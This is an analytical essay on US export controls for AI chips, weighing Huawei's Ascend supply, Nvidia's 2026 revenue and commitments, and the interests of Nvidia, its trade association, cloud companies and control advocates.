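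Huawei's published plans didn't show its individual chips catching up quickly either. It announced that the Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would perform 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 8,000. A buyer would need seven or eight of them to match one Blackwell Ultra. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, which works but uses more electricity. This would matter less in the Gulf, where energy is cheap, than in Singapore, where land and power are scarce.

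All of this may have changed by the end of 2026. If Huawei has since doubled its output more than once, it could supply a few foreign customers, but it would still have to sell Chinese customers fewer chips than they want. Those customers can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing wants them to stop depending on American technology.

Using Huawei's Ascend chips also carries a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that it could violate US export controls, because the chips were probably designed or made with American technology without permission. A Malaysian data center that installed them might therefore lose access to Nvidia's chips. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a small national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. The episode suggests that some governments want a Chinese option and that American pressure can make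 them give it up.

Buyers can't easily avoid the controls by switching from Nvidia to another supplier. AMD is also American, and its chips fall under the same controls. Chip designers in allied countries mostly rely on the same few advanced factories and on American design software, so their chips can fall under the controls too. The South Korean chipmaker Rebellions plans to combine its chips with Nvidia's processors in a system for SK Telecom, but Observer reports that the companies don't expect the system to be available before 2028. Even then, it would supplement Nvidia's products more than replace them.

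For most buyers, the realistic alternative to owning American chips is renting them from an American cloud company. Renting keeps these buyers reliant on American technology, which suits the US government, but it may also make them more eager to find a supplier that no foreign government controls.

### Whether scarce chips leave buyers a choice

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors concerned about the November rule that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong," according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. With demand that high, Nvidia can sell the same chips to another customer if one can't get a license.

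Nvidia's results support her view. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Both figures had more than doubled in a year, and Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter. These results make it hard to argue that foreign customers were leaving in large numbers. The controls may still have cost Nvidia money, since it might have raised its prices further with more bidders.

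When chips are scarce, much of the burden of export controls shifts from the seller to the buyer. If Nvidia redirects 10,000 GPUs from Jakarta to Ohio, its revenue stays about the same, but the company in Jakarta may have to wait a year. The total number of chips in the world doesn't change, but more of them end up in places where no license is needed, which is what supporters of the controls want.

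But scarcity can also make buyers more interested in Chinese chips. Companies usually choose Nvidia over Huawei when they can get either, but those that can't get Nvidia's chips at any price will take whatever works. Huawei's small supply keeps such buyers from switching, and that supply could grow faster than their preference for Nvidia changes.

Nvidia is also at risk if the shortage ends. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and factory capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, largely because of long contracts for memory. Nvidia must pay for these even if customers order less. If demand fell in 2028, for example, and Nvidia couldn't sell to Southeast Asia, it would lose sales it couldn't replace, because no other customers would be waiting for the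 chips.

The counterclaim is more convincing for 2026 and 2027, since American chips are better, Huawei's are in short supply and Nvidia can sell everything it makes. Opponents of strict terms have a better case over ten years, because a government that has waited two years for an American license may finance another supplier, and it may not come back when the license rules improve.

### Nvidia, its trade association and the supporters of controls

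Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for 33 years, argued that limiting access to American technology strengthens Chinese competitors. In an interview a few weeks before he resigned, he said of the restrictions, "I think we made a mistake, and this mistake is hard to unwind," according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. He wanted the United States to serve the Chinese market for as long as it could.

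Huang's argument is mainly about sales to China, where it is more plausible than elsewhere. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips buys Huawei's, and Huawei can use the income to improve the next generation. But if Huawei has no chips to export, it earns nothing when Nvidia can't sell to a German company. So anyone who uses the argument against strict terms for allies needs separate evidence that allied buyers would switch.

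Nvidia earns more if it can sell to everyone. Observer reports that a Senate letter cited more than $4.8 billion in purchases by Megaspeed since June 2024, so Nvidia has also profited from at least one customer that US officials suspect of diversion. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, as Stan reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The scandal may have made politicians less willing to listen to Nvidia, but it doesn't affect how many chips Huawei can make.

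Nvidia's statements to investors about the near future are probably more reliable than its statements to politicians, because investors can sue over misleading ones. But Kress's remark and Huang's warning are compatible, because a company can sell all its chips this year and still fear a stronger competitor in ten years.

Nvidia has also changed how it supervises its own sales by setting up an export control committee, to which its trade compliance team will report, according to Bonifacic (2026), *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*. This may help if managers ignored problems the team previously found. The conflict of interest remains, since the committee belongs to the company that earns money from the sale.

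The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, warned in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would give up important markets to competitors. It has also questioned whether tracking chips is feasible. The association is a good source on technical burdens because its members know better than anyone what such rules would cost them. But they would bear little of the harm if diverted chips strengthened a foreign military, so the association is a less useful guide to how strict the rules should be.

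Before the November rule, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described rented computing power as a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. It also warned that H200 sales would help China develop better models. The institute, which supports controls, acknowledged that restrictions involve real trade-offs with competitiveness and innovation. Its support for closing the rental gap is more credible because it acknowledged these trade-offs and doesn't sell chips.

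Some supporters of the controls could benefit financially from them. The American AI developer Anthropic has long argued for strict chip controls, which would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, which are easier to get when fewer foreigners can buy them. Its security argument may still be right, and so may Nvidia's argument about competition.

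The large American cloud companies have mixed interests. Stricter terms make it harder for them to serve Chinese customers abroad, and under the 2026 draft they might have needed licenses for their own data centers in Europe. But the November rule exempts them from the license requirement in five growing markets where their local competitors have to apply. In the quarter before the rule, Nvidia's data center sales to hyperscalers rose 71 percent from a year earlier to $60.1 billion, while its sales to other cloud companies, industry and enterprises rose 195 percent to $47.5 billion. The faster-growing group includes many American companies, but also the foreign cloud companies that the new requirements burden most.
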